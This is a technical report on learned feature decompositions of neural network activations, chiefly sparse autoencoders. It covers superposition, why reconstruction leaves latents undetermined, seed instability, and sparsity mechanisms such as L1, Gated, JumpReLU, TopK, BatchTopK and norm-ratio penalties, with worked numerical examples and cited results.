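# Importance ordering, grouping and activation sparsity in learned feature decompositions of neural networks

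## What a feature decomposition is, and what reconstruction leaves undecided

A feature decomposition rewrites a neural network's internal activations as a combination of learned components, called latents, in the hope that a person can understand each latent on its own. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. The most widely used kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the first network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to neuroscientists who looked for sparse codes that could describe natural images, and dates its use on language models with billions of parameters to about 2024.

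The basic aim of training is for the latents, added together, to reconstruct the original activation closely. Very different sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so this aim leaves much about the latents undecided.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for one token is a list of numbers called the activation vector, with several hundred numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one. We can picture this vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A neuron is one coordinate of that space.

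One way to interpret an activation vector is to take a single neuron and collect the inputs on which its value is high. This works for some neurons in image models, which respond to curves at a particular angle and little else, but it usually fails in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

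Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, may arise partly because feature directions are not aligned with the neuron axes. Suppose two neurons represent two features, meaning two properties of the input, along perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the feature directions do not overlap and no information is lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish polysemantic neurons from the stronger phenomenon of superposition, in which the feature directions overlap.

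In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Features on nearly perpendicular directions interfere, because each one also registers weakly as the others. If features rarely occur together, this interference is rare too and does little harm to the network's performance. They showed this in a tiny network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

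That was a toy network, and Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can form even when features do not outnumber neurons. Whether or not superposition occurs, the neuron is the wrong unit, and researchers have to look for directions in activation space, possibly more of them than the space has dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

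An ordinary autoencoder learns to copy its input through a narrow middle layer, which forces it to compress the input. In an SAE, the middle layer can be wider than the input, but only a few of its units may be nonzero at once. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, the intuition is that a body of text covers a huge number of concepts, while any one sentence contains few.

In symbols, an SAE with m latents computes

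z = ReLU(W a + b)

â = D z + c = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here a is the activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z has one entry for each latent, and zⱼ is the activation of latent j on this input. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's direction dⱼ, a column of the matrix D, then sums the results and adds a second bias c to give the reconstruction â. Each direction is called an atom, and the atoms form the dictionary. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖² small on average, usually with a penalty or cap that keeps most entries of z at zero.

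*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as a pair made up of an activation, which varies with the input, and a fixed direction. A latent may or may not capture a feature, which is a property that the network itself represents.

Three latents in a plane make an example small enough to compute by hand. Shi and colleagues take three directions of length one at 120° to each other:

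d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions and has no biases. The activation a = (2, 0) is two units of d₁. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly. Three features fit into two dimensions without error if only one is present at a time.

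The scheme starts to fail when two features are present. For a = d₁ + d₂, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, and the reconstruction points in the right direction but has half the correct length. If all three features are present in equal strength, the directions sum to zero. The activation is then identical to that of an input with no features, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

### Why reconstruction does not settle the latents

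The simplest autoencoder has no ReLU, no biases, and fewer latents than dimensions. It reconstructs the activation a as DWa. Replacing D with DA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every reconstruction unchanged but makes each latent a mixture of the old ones. Training can find the best subspace, the flat slice through activation space that preserves the most variance. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) points out that one set of axes within that subspace is as good as another. Principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for finding this subspace, picks out specific axes only by also requiring them to be perpendicular and ranked by variance.

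The problem remains with a ReLU and a larger dictionary. In the earlier example of three directions in the plane, we can multiply the encoder weights by ⅔ and give every latent a bias of 2. For a = (2, 0), the activations are then 10/3, 4/3 and 4/3. The three directions sum to zero, so the part common to all three activations cancels and the decoder again returns (2, 0). This version is exact for every activation of length up to 3, including those the first encoder got wrong, and it stays exact if all three directions are rotated together by any angle. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore have zero reconstruction error, and reconstruction gives no basis for choosing among them.

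Sparsity can be a reason to prefer one dictionary over others that reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose each activation lies along just one of d₁, d₂ or d₃. The original dictionary can code each activation with one active latent, whereas a dictionary rotated by, for example, 30° needs two.

Some theorems give conditions under which sparsity makes a decomposition unique. The classical condition, as set out by Wang and colleagues, uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with k or fewer active latents. The three directions above have a spark of 3, so codes with one active latent are unique, but codes with two are not, at least if latent activations may be negative, since −d₃ = d₁ + d₂. Wang and colleagues also cite a result by Song and colleagues that if an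 SAE reaches zero reconstruction error with exactly k active latents, its learned latents are unique up to order and scale.

These conditions are hard to meet. Reconstructions of real language-model activations always have some error, and checking the spark of a large dictionary is computationally intractable. Related guarantees require atoms to overlap little, but Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

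Even when a decomposition is unique, it is unique only up to the order of its latents. Applying the same permutation to the rows of W, the entries of b and the columns of D leaves the SAE's function unchanged. A latent's index therefore carries no information, and we cannot compare two SAEs position by position. Scale is also undetermined, because doubling a latent's activation and halving its atom gives the same reconstruction, but training usually removes this freedom by fixing every atom at length one.

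### The same data with a different seed

These ambiguities might rarely matter if training settled on much the same latents every time. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights.

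Paulo and Belrose paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Requiring both is sensible because Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when the reconstructions are exact, two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and fire in proportion on every input.

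Under this rule the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more. About 35% of an average SAE's latents had no partner in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero with more seeds. SAEs with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents.

The 42% figure depends a good deal on the set-up. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per input lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. SAEs trained with a penalty on activation size overlapped more than those that keep only the k largest activations. Earlier work with smaller penalised SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared.

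Many of the unshared latents are readable, although a language model's descriptions of them score lower on average. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, fires on fragments inside longer words. A single training run evidently misses latents that a reader would have wanted. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the many local optima of the loss, and conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing activation space rather than the list of features the model truly uses.

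In a larger follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that a latent had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing under another seed. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier 42% because they matched decoder directions only and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Because the unstable latents fire less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable latent removed. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage to reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

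They find that the directions of the unstable latents concentrate in a lower-dimensional subspace, which recurs across seeds even though the individual latents do not. This is the same ambiguity of axes as in the linear autoencoder, where training finds the same subspace each time but different axes within it.

### What researchers ask for besides reconstruction

Since reconstruction alone does not determine which of these solutions to use, researchers add other requirements. Activation sparsity requires that only a few latents be active on each input. Importance ordering requires a fixed order of latents, starting with those that contribute most to the reconstruction. Grouping requires that related latents be placed together, so that a reader can treat them as one unit.

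Sparsity, ordering and grouping are useful mostly because they save the reader time. With sparsity, someone who wants to know what the model represented at one token has to look up 64 latents, as in the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, rather than 16,384. With an order, the reader can start with the most important latents and stop early, and a latent's number has some meaning. Grouping collects latents that each capture part of one idea and would otherwise be scattered across the dictionary. If subspaces, rather than individual latents, recur across seeds, a group may also be more dependable to study than any latent in it. However, each requirement rules out some solutions, so the best reconstruction under it can be no better than the best reconstruction without it.

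Five measures recur in comparisons of decompositions, though how much trust each deserves is a separate question.

- The fraction of variance unexplained is the average reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a reconstruction that always returns the mean.
- Language-model loss recovered is a test of what the reconstruction is worth to the network. Researchers put â in place of a, let the model run on, and measure its error in predicting the next token. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as before, and 0 that it does no better than with the activation deleted.
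- L0 is the average number of latents active on one input.
- The automated interpretability score starts from a description that a language model writes after seeing texts on which a latent fires. The score is how well that description predicts where the latent fires on other texts.
- Sparse probing takes a concept with known labels, such as whether a text is in French, and measures how accurately one latent or a handful of them can classify it.

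## Activation sparsity: penalties, budgets and ratios of norms

A ReLU sets negative values to zero, but that alone can leave many latents active. In the earlier example of three directions in the plane, an SAE with three active latents reconstructed (2, 0) exactly, as did one with a single active latent. Training therefore needs another rule to keep latents at zero. A penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with latent activity, while a budget fixes how many latents may be active. Researchers have also tried penalising a ratio of norms, which depends on how concentrated the activations are, not on their overall size.

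### What the rules do to a single latent

Suppose an activation vector lies a units along an atom of length one. If the latent's activation is z, which cannot be negative, the reconstruction error is (a − z)². If the loss has no other term, z = a minimizes it.

The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values. An L1 penalty of weight λ turns the loss into

(a − z)² + λz

The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best z is 0. With λ = 1, an activation of 3 becomes 2.5, one of 0.8 becomes 0.3, and anything below 0.5 becomes 0.

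An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for every nonzero activation, whatever its size. If the latent is active, the loss is lowest at z = a, where it equals λ. If z = 0, the loss is a². The latent should therefore be active when a is greater than √λ. With λ = 1, a = 3 gives z = 3 because 1 is less than 9, and a = 0.8 gives z = 0 because 0.64 is less than 1.

A budget limits how many latents can be active without penalizing their activations. If two latents with perpendicular atoms have activations of 3 and 0.8, a budget of one active latent keeps the 3 and drops the 0.8, and a budget of two keeps both unchanged.

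The L1 penalty causes shrinkage because it lowers every active latent by the same amount, λ/2, so the reconstruction is too short even when the right latents are active. Weak activations lose a larger fraction of their value. The activation of 0.8 falls by more than half, and the activation of 3 falls by a sixth. Removing the 0.8 would require a penalty weight of 1.6, which would also lower the 3 to 2.2. A single weight therefore controls both the number of active latents and the error in their magnitudes.

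These formulas are exact only for perpendicular atoms. When atoms overlap, changing one latent changes the error left for the others to correct, but an L1 penalty still favors smaller magnitudes.

### L1 penalties and Gated SAEs

Early SAEs for language models used L1 because an L0 penalty gives no gradient to follow. Lowering an activation from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the L1 norm by 0.1 but doesn't change the number of active latents. With L1, the atoms must also have a fixed length, since training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the atoms to match.

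In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) measured the shrinkage in a toy network that represents 22 sparse features in eight dimensions. Bal trained SAEs with about four active latents per input, froze the choice of active latents, and refitted only their magnitudes. Refitting raised the magnitudes in the L1 SAE by 22.5% and closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap. In an SAE with a fixed budget, it changed the magnitudes by only 0.05%. Most of the L1 SAE's gap therefore came from underestimated magnitudes rather than a bad choice of latents.

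Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the choice of active latents from the estimate of their magnitudes. Each latent in a Gated SAE has a gate that opens when one linear function of the activation vector is positive. A second linear function gives the latent's magnitude if the gate is open. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate values, so it can close a gate but does not reduce the magnitude of a latent whose gate is open.

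The gate is either open or closed, so the main reconstruction error gives it no gradient. A Gated SAE therefore has an extra loss term that measures how well the gate values would reconstruct the activation if they were used as magnitudes. When Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) removed this term from a variant of the method in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the fraction of language-model loss recovered fell to 0.27 and 98% of the latents died.

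On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as the L1 SAEs of the time to reconstruct activations comparably well, and they showed no shrinkage at typical settings.

### JumpReLU and the gradient of a threshold

A single threshold can do the work of a gate. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with the JumpReLU function, which acts on the pre-activation u, the latent's entry in W a + b:

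JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent has its own threshold θ, learned during training. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 3 when its feature is present and 0.8 when it is absent. A ReLU leaves both values unchanged. Lowering the bias by 0.8 removes the false positive but also reduces the 3 to 2.2. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 sets the 0.8 to 0 and keeps the 3.

The training loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active latents, which is the L0 penalty that seemed impossible to train with. A small change in θ usually doesn't change the loss on any one input, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero. But the goal of training is to lower the average loss over all inputs, which does change smoothly with θ.

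Raising θ by a tiny amount δ switches the latent off on inputs whose pre-activations lie between θ and θ + δ. These make up a fraction p(θ)δ of all inputs, where p is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations. On each of them the penalty falls by λ and the reconstruction error rises, on average by some amount R(θ). Dividing by δ gives

d(average loss)/dθ = (R(θ) − λ) p(θ)

In the one-latent example, switching off an activation of size θ adds θ² to the error. The derivative is negative for θ below √λ and positive above it, so the threshold converges to √λ, the same cut-off as before.

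To estimate this derivative from a batch, training uses only the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. If the window is too narrow, it contains few inputs and the estimate is noisy; if it is too wide, the estimate is biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a width of 0.001, with activations scaled so that their mean square was 1. The forward pass uses the true jump, and the backward pass substitutes an artificial derivative that is nonzero only inside the window, a method called a straight-through estimator.

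The L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights train on reconstruction alone, so nothing rewards smaller magnitudes.

In tests on several layers of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using SAEs with 131,000 latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more closely than Gated SAEs at every sparsity level, and about as well as or slightly better than SAEs with a fixed budget. Randomly chosen latents from all three were similarly interpretable. The JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than the Gated SAEs. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

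λ controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so reaching a chosen L0 can take several training runs. More recent versions build a target L0 into training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a large set of JumpReLU SAEs on the Qwen3 models, with targets including 80 and 160. The target made little difference to the variance explained, but higher targets generally preserved the model's predictions better.

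### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. Dropping the penalty removes the cause of shrinkage, and setting k lets the researcher choose L0 directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied this older idea to language models. At a given L0, their TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than L1 SAEs and about as well as Gated ones.

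They also found fewer spurious activations in TopK latents than in ReLU latents. They built a simple explanation of each latent from short text patterns and tested it on other text. The explanations for TopK latents matched more than 1.5 times as many of the true activations as those for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision.

An SAE can reconstruct activations better than another and still recover fewer features. Bal counted a feature of the toy network as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some atom was at least 0.90. With eight or nine active latents, a TopK SAE had less than an eighth of an L1 SAE's reconstruction error but recovered 23% of the features, while the L1 SAE recovered 27%. With about four active latents, the TopK SAE recovered all of the features and the L1 SAE recovered 77%. In this toy network, the number of active latents affected recovery more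 than the choice between a penalty and a budget.

A budget makes dead latents a serious problem. A latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error on that input, so the reconstruction error can never revive a latent that stays outside on every input. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions. To reduce this, they started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects its own atom, and added an auxiliary loss that trains the most active dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

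TopK also gives every input the same number of latents, although some inputs contain more to represent than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the budget to a batch of n inputs, keeping the n × k largest activations regardless of which inputs they come from.

Suppose k = 2 and two inputs have pre-activations (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first input, and 1 and 0.3 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both inputs, which are 5, 4 and 3 from the first and 1 from the second. If the atoms are perpendicular, BatchTopK reduces the total squared error from 9.09 to 0.18 with the same average number of active latents.

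Under BatchTopK, the code for one input depends on the rest of its batch, which would make it awkward to interpret a single text. After training, BatchTopK therefore switches to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. It is then a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all latents.

In tests with k set to 16, 32 and 64, BatchTopK reconstructed activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did and damaged the models' predictions less. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every k, but damaged the model's predictions less only at k = 16. The number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. Inputs with few active latents included the start-of-text marker, which carries little information.

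Bussmann and colleagues did not test the interpretability of BatchTopK SAEs, but they expected it to be similar to that of TopK SAEs because the architectures are so close. All the SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use BatchTopK with a fixed threshold after training.

### One derivation for several activation functions

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders from a single problem. Fix the dictionary D and the decoder bias c, and look for the code z that minimises

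½‖a − Dz − c‖² + λR(z)

where R is some measure of how far z is from sparse. A standard way to solve this is the proximal gradient method, which alternates between two steps. One moves z a little in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error. The other applies the proximal operator of the sparsity term, which maps a vector u to the v that minimises

½‖v − u‖² + λR(v)

It thus looks for a vector close to u that also has a low penalty.

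Start from z = 0 and take one step of size 1. The error-reducing step gives Dᵀ(a − c), the dot product of each atom with the centred activation. If we then replace Dᵀ with a learned matrix W and −Dᵀc with a learned bias b, the whole step becomes

z = prox(W a + b)

which has the form of an SAE encoder, with the proximal operator as its activation function. The choice of R determines which one:

| Sparsity term, with z ≥ 0 | Effect on each entry u of W a + b | Activation function |
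|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty of weight λ | u − λ if positive, otherwise 0 | ReLU with a shift |
| L0 penalty of weight λ | u if u ≥ √(2λ), otherwise 0 | JumpReLU |
| At most k nonzero entries | u if positive and among the k largest, otherwise 0 | TopK |

The first two rows repeat the one-latent calculation. The cut-offs are λ and √(2λ) rather than λ/2 and √λ only because the error is multiplied by ½ here, so λ = ½ gives the same results as λ = 1 did earlier. The derivation also extends to BatchTopK if we treat the codes for a batch as one long vector with at most n × k nonzero entries.

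One step from zero solves the sparse coding problem exactly only when the atoms are perpendicular, and an SAE's atoms cannot all be perpendicular because it has far more atoms than dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, the encoder returned ½ and ½ for an input containing one unit of each of two features. Learned encoder weights can reduce such errors, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that an encoder with several steps could reduce them further. The derivation shows what rule each activation function implements, but not that the latents match features in the network.

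### Should a latent have two signs?

All three rows of the table require non-negative activations. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake for concepts with two opposite ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. If a direction d represents such a concept, a non-negative code needs one latent for d and another for −d. Their rule, AbsTopK, drops the requirement and keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. In one of their examples, a latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

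They compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK reconstructed activations better at most sparsity levels. Across six benchmark tasks and eight model layers, it had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one, and lost in seven. Its lead was most consistent in removing spurious correlations, such as separating a person's gender from their profession. It lost, for example, on sparse probing at one layer of Qwen3-4B, where it scored 0.81 against 0.84 for TopK. These SAEs had between 51 and 256 active latents, depending on the model, so the results provide little evidence about very sparse codes.

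Superposition is a reason to doubt that a latent's two signs will usually have opposite meanings. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues placed unrelated features in opposite directions to save space. A signed latent on that axis would represent both features, and its sign would only distinguish them. Such pairs are also a problem for non-negative latents. If a latent's atom points along one feature, the latent cannot fire for the other, but a comparison that ignores sign counts both as recovered. Bal found features of this kind even in a well-trained SAE.

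Wieciech and colleagues tested the question on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B by training a Gated SAE whose latents can be positive or negative and are zero in a band around the middle. With 16,384 latents, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary Gated SAE with 32,768, or slightly more, and a much smaller share of its latents were dead. But in a blinded audit of what the latents responded to, the two signs rarely formed a nameable opposition, either in this SAE or in the alternatives they tested.

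Signed latents therefore save dictionary space more reliably than they capture opposite concepts. A reader usually has to describe each sign separately, which offsets much of the saving. The signs may be more useful for intervention. Wieciech and colleagues found that varying a single signed latent moved the model's behaviour in both directions, while varying a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative latents did not.

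### Ratios of norms and Hoyer density

The L2 norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio L1/L2 measures how spread out the numbers are. If only one of n entries is nonzero, the two norms are equal and the ratio is 1. If all n entries have the same size s, the L1 norm is ns, the L2 norm is √n s, and the ratio is √n. Hoyer density rescales this range to run from 0 to 1:

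density = (L1/L2 − 1) / (√n − 1)

Scaling every entry by the same positive number scales both norms equally, so their ratio and the density stay the same. For example, (3, 0.8) and (30, 8) both have an L1/L2 ratio of 1.22 and a density of 0.54. Training therefore cannot lower this penalty by shrinking all the activations together, which removes the usual cause of shrinkage.

The penalty does change the activations relative to one another. For positive entries, differentiating L1/L2 shows that the penalty pushes an entry down if it is smaller than L2²/L1 and up if it is larger. For (3, 0.8) this threshold is 9.64/3.8, or about 2.5, so the penalty pushes 0.8 down and 3 up, whereas an L1 penalty pushes both down.

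Hoyer density is easy to misread as the fraction of entries that are active. Suppose four of 100 entries are nonzero and equal. The ratio is √4 = 2, so the density is (2 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 0.11, although only 0.04 of the entries are active. More generally, a list with k nonzero entries has a density of at most

(√k − 1) / (√n − 1)

and reaches this limit when the entries are equal. The fraction k/n is not an upper bound. Squaring L1/L2 gives a more intuitive number, the effective number of active entries, which is 4 in this example. Densities are also hard to compare between dictionaries of different sizes. Four equal entries among 10,000 have a density of only 0.01.

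### Sparse for each input, or sparse for each latent

The activations of an SAE on a batch form a table with a row for each input and a column for each latent. We can measure density along a row, to see whether an input has few active latents, or down a column, to see whether a latent responds to few inputs. The two can disagree:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Density of the row |
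|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Density of the column | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Input 2 has the lowest possible density, but its only active latent fires on every input, so that latent can't distinguish Input 2 from the others. Input 1 has the highest possible density, even though three of its four active latents fire on no other input.

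L1 and L0 penalties do not distinguish rows from columns, because the sum of all the entries, or the count of the nonzero ones, is the same whether it is taken by row or by column. The table has seven nonzero entries, so L0 is 7/4 = 1.75. Adding up how often each latent fires gives the same number, 1 + ¼ + ¼ + ¼. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, the average latent fires on one input in 256. But L0 would also be 64 if 64 latents fired on every input and all the others were dead.

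The choice between rows and columns matters for a ratio of norms because the division happens within each row (one input) or each column (one latent). The pseudocode in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) computes Hoyer density for each column, averages it over latents and adds it to the loss. This favours latents that respond strongly to a few inputs, which this report calls low activation density. A penalty along the rows favours describing each input with a few latents.

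A rule that applies only to rows, such as TopK or a row penalty, does not prevent latents from dying, because it treats a code that uses the same few latents every time the same as a varied one. A column penalty would give a poor score to a latent that fires on every input, but it is less useful for latents that rarely or never fire. A latent that fires on one input in the batch already has the minimum density, and the density of one that never fires is undefined because both norms are zero. In a batch of a few thousand inputs, a rare but useful latent may look the same as a dead one.

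### Adding a penalty to TopK

Since TopK was a way to avoid the L1 penalty, researchers had little reason to combine the two. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) argue that a penalty can still be useful with a budget. A latent that just misses the top k on an input may have a substantial activation before selection, and the reconstruction error does not reduce it. They tested two penalties on the activations before selection, in separate training runs.

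The off-support penalty is an L1 penalty on the latents that TopK did not select for the input. With k = 1 and activations of 3 and 0.8, it penalizes only the 0.8. It should make latents more selective without shrinking the activations that the decoder uses.

The ratio penalty is L1/L2 along each row, including the selected latents. It concentrates the code on fewer latents, consistent with the calculation for (3, 0.8). In the trained SAEs, the largest activation was higher than in plain TopK, and the others decreased faster.

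Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selected for at least one input in the batch. Other latents get no gradient from the reconstruction error to oppose the penalty, so it could kill them. When Jacquier and colleagues removed this restriction from the off-support penalty, the number of dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514 in one SAE with 8,192 latents.

They trained SAEs on image embeddings, the vectors in which a vision model summarises a picture. The embeddings came from three models, CLIP ViT-L/14, SigLIP2 and a ViT-L/16 trained on labelled images, and from two datasets, ImageNet-1K and Open Images V7. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, with k set to 32, 64 or 128, and each result is an average over three seeds. Their main measure of interpretability, the monosemanticity score, is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, with more weight on strong activations.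 The table gives the results for k = 64, with the fraction of variance explained before the slash and the mean monosemanticity after it:

| Vision model and dataset | TopK | With off-support penalty | With ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.824 / 0.464 | 0.824 / 0.505 | 0.826 / 0.483 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.758 / 0.386 | 0.759 / 0.424 | 0.767 / 0.401 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.827 / 0.576 | 0.828 / 0.591 | 0.830 / 0.575 |
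| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.752 / 0.519 | 0.753 / 0.545 | 0.759 / 0.522 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.808 / 0.239 | 0.810 / 0.309 | 0.824 / 0.289 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.704 / 0.129 | 0.706 / 0.217 | 0.720 / 0.195 |

The off-support penalty raised monosemanticity by 0.008 to 0.128 across all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k, and never reduced the variance explained by more than 0.001. The ratio penalty gave smaller gains in monosemanticity, and almost none for SigLIP2, but slightly better reconstructions throughout. It tended to increase the number of dead latents, while the off-support penalty tended to reduce it.

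The ratio penalty also made the SAEs less dependent on the exact k used in training. Their reconstructions degraded less when Jacquier and colleagues kept fewer latents than in training, and a classifier could identify an image's class from fewer latents. Keeping more latents than in training made plain TopK worse but had almost no effect on SAEs trained with either penalty.

Reconstruction barely worsened, partly because of how they chose the penalty's weight. For each combination, they searched for the weight that gave the highest monosemanticity while keeping reconstruction on held-out images as good as plain TopK's. A heavier penalty can do harm. But the search does not fully account for the gains, because monosemanticity improved over a wide range of weights. The share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class also rose, although the search did not use this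 measure. For the ViT at k = 32, the off-support penalty raised this share from 24% to 38%, so most of the images still belonged to other classes.

Reducing the budget k also makes latents more selective, so it provides a comparison for the penalty's gains. With CLIP on ImageNet, plain TopK at k = 32 has a monosemanticity of 0.498 and explains 0.775 of the variance. Keeping k at 64 and adding the off-support penalty gives 0.505 and 0.824, so the penalty raises monosemanticity about as much as halving the budget does, with much better reconstruction. With the ViT on ImageNet, halving the budget raises monosemanticity to 0.346, compared with 0.309 for the penalty at k = 64, but reconstruction is again worse.

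Jacquier and colleagues used only image embeddings and one dictionary size, so it is unknown whether the same penalties would help on language model activations. They propose testing BatchTopK SAEs next.

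## When sparser features are worse features

Sparsity saves a reader time, but many researchers also expect it to reveal the network's own features. The argument has three steps:

1. A network's features are sparse. Each one is a single direction in activation space, and only a few are active on any one input.
2. The sparsest code that still reconstructs the activations accurately uses those features as its latents.
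3. Sparser latents are therefore easier to interpret.

The argument works for the earlier example of three directions in a plane. In language models, each step of the argument has exceptions, some of which make a sparser dictionary worse than a denser one.

### Features that are active most of the time

SAEs learn some latents that fire on a large share of tokens, even though training discourages frequent firing. These latents could be artefacts of training or could match features that really are active that often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They counted a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

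In one experiment, researchers found the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE trained on layer 25 and set that part of every activation to zero. A new SAE trained on the edited activations learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The density therefore comes from the network's activations.

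Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction, and each pair functions as a single latent that can take positive or negative values.

Sun and colleagues worked out what some of the dense latents do:

- Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The model needs this all the time, for example to predict when a full stop is due.
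- At layer 25, 21 dense latents, a fifth of the total there, promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- About 40% of the dense latents at that layer lie partly in directions with little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing one pair of them changed how uncertain the model's predictions were.
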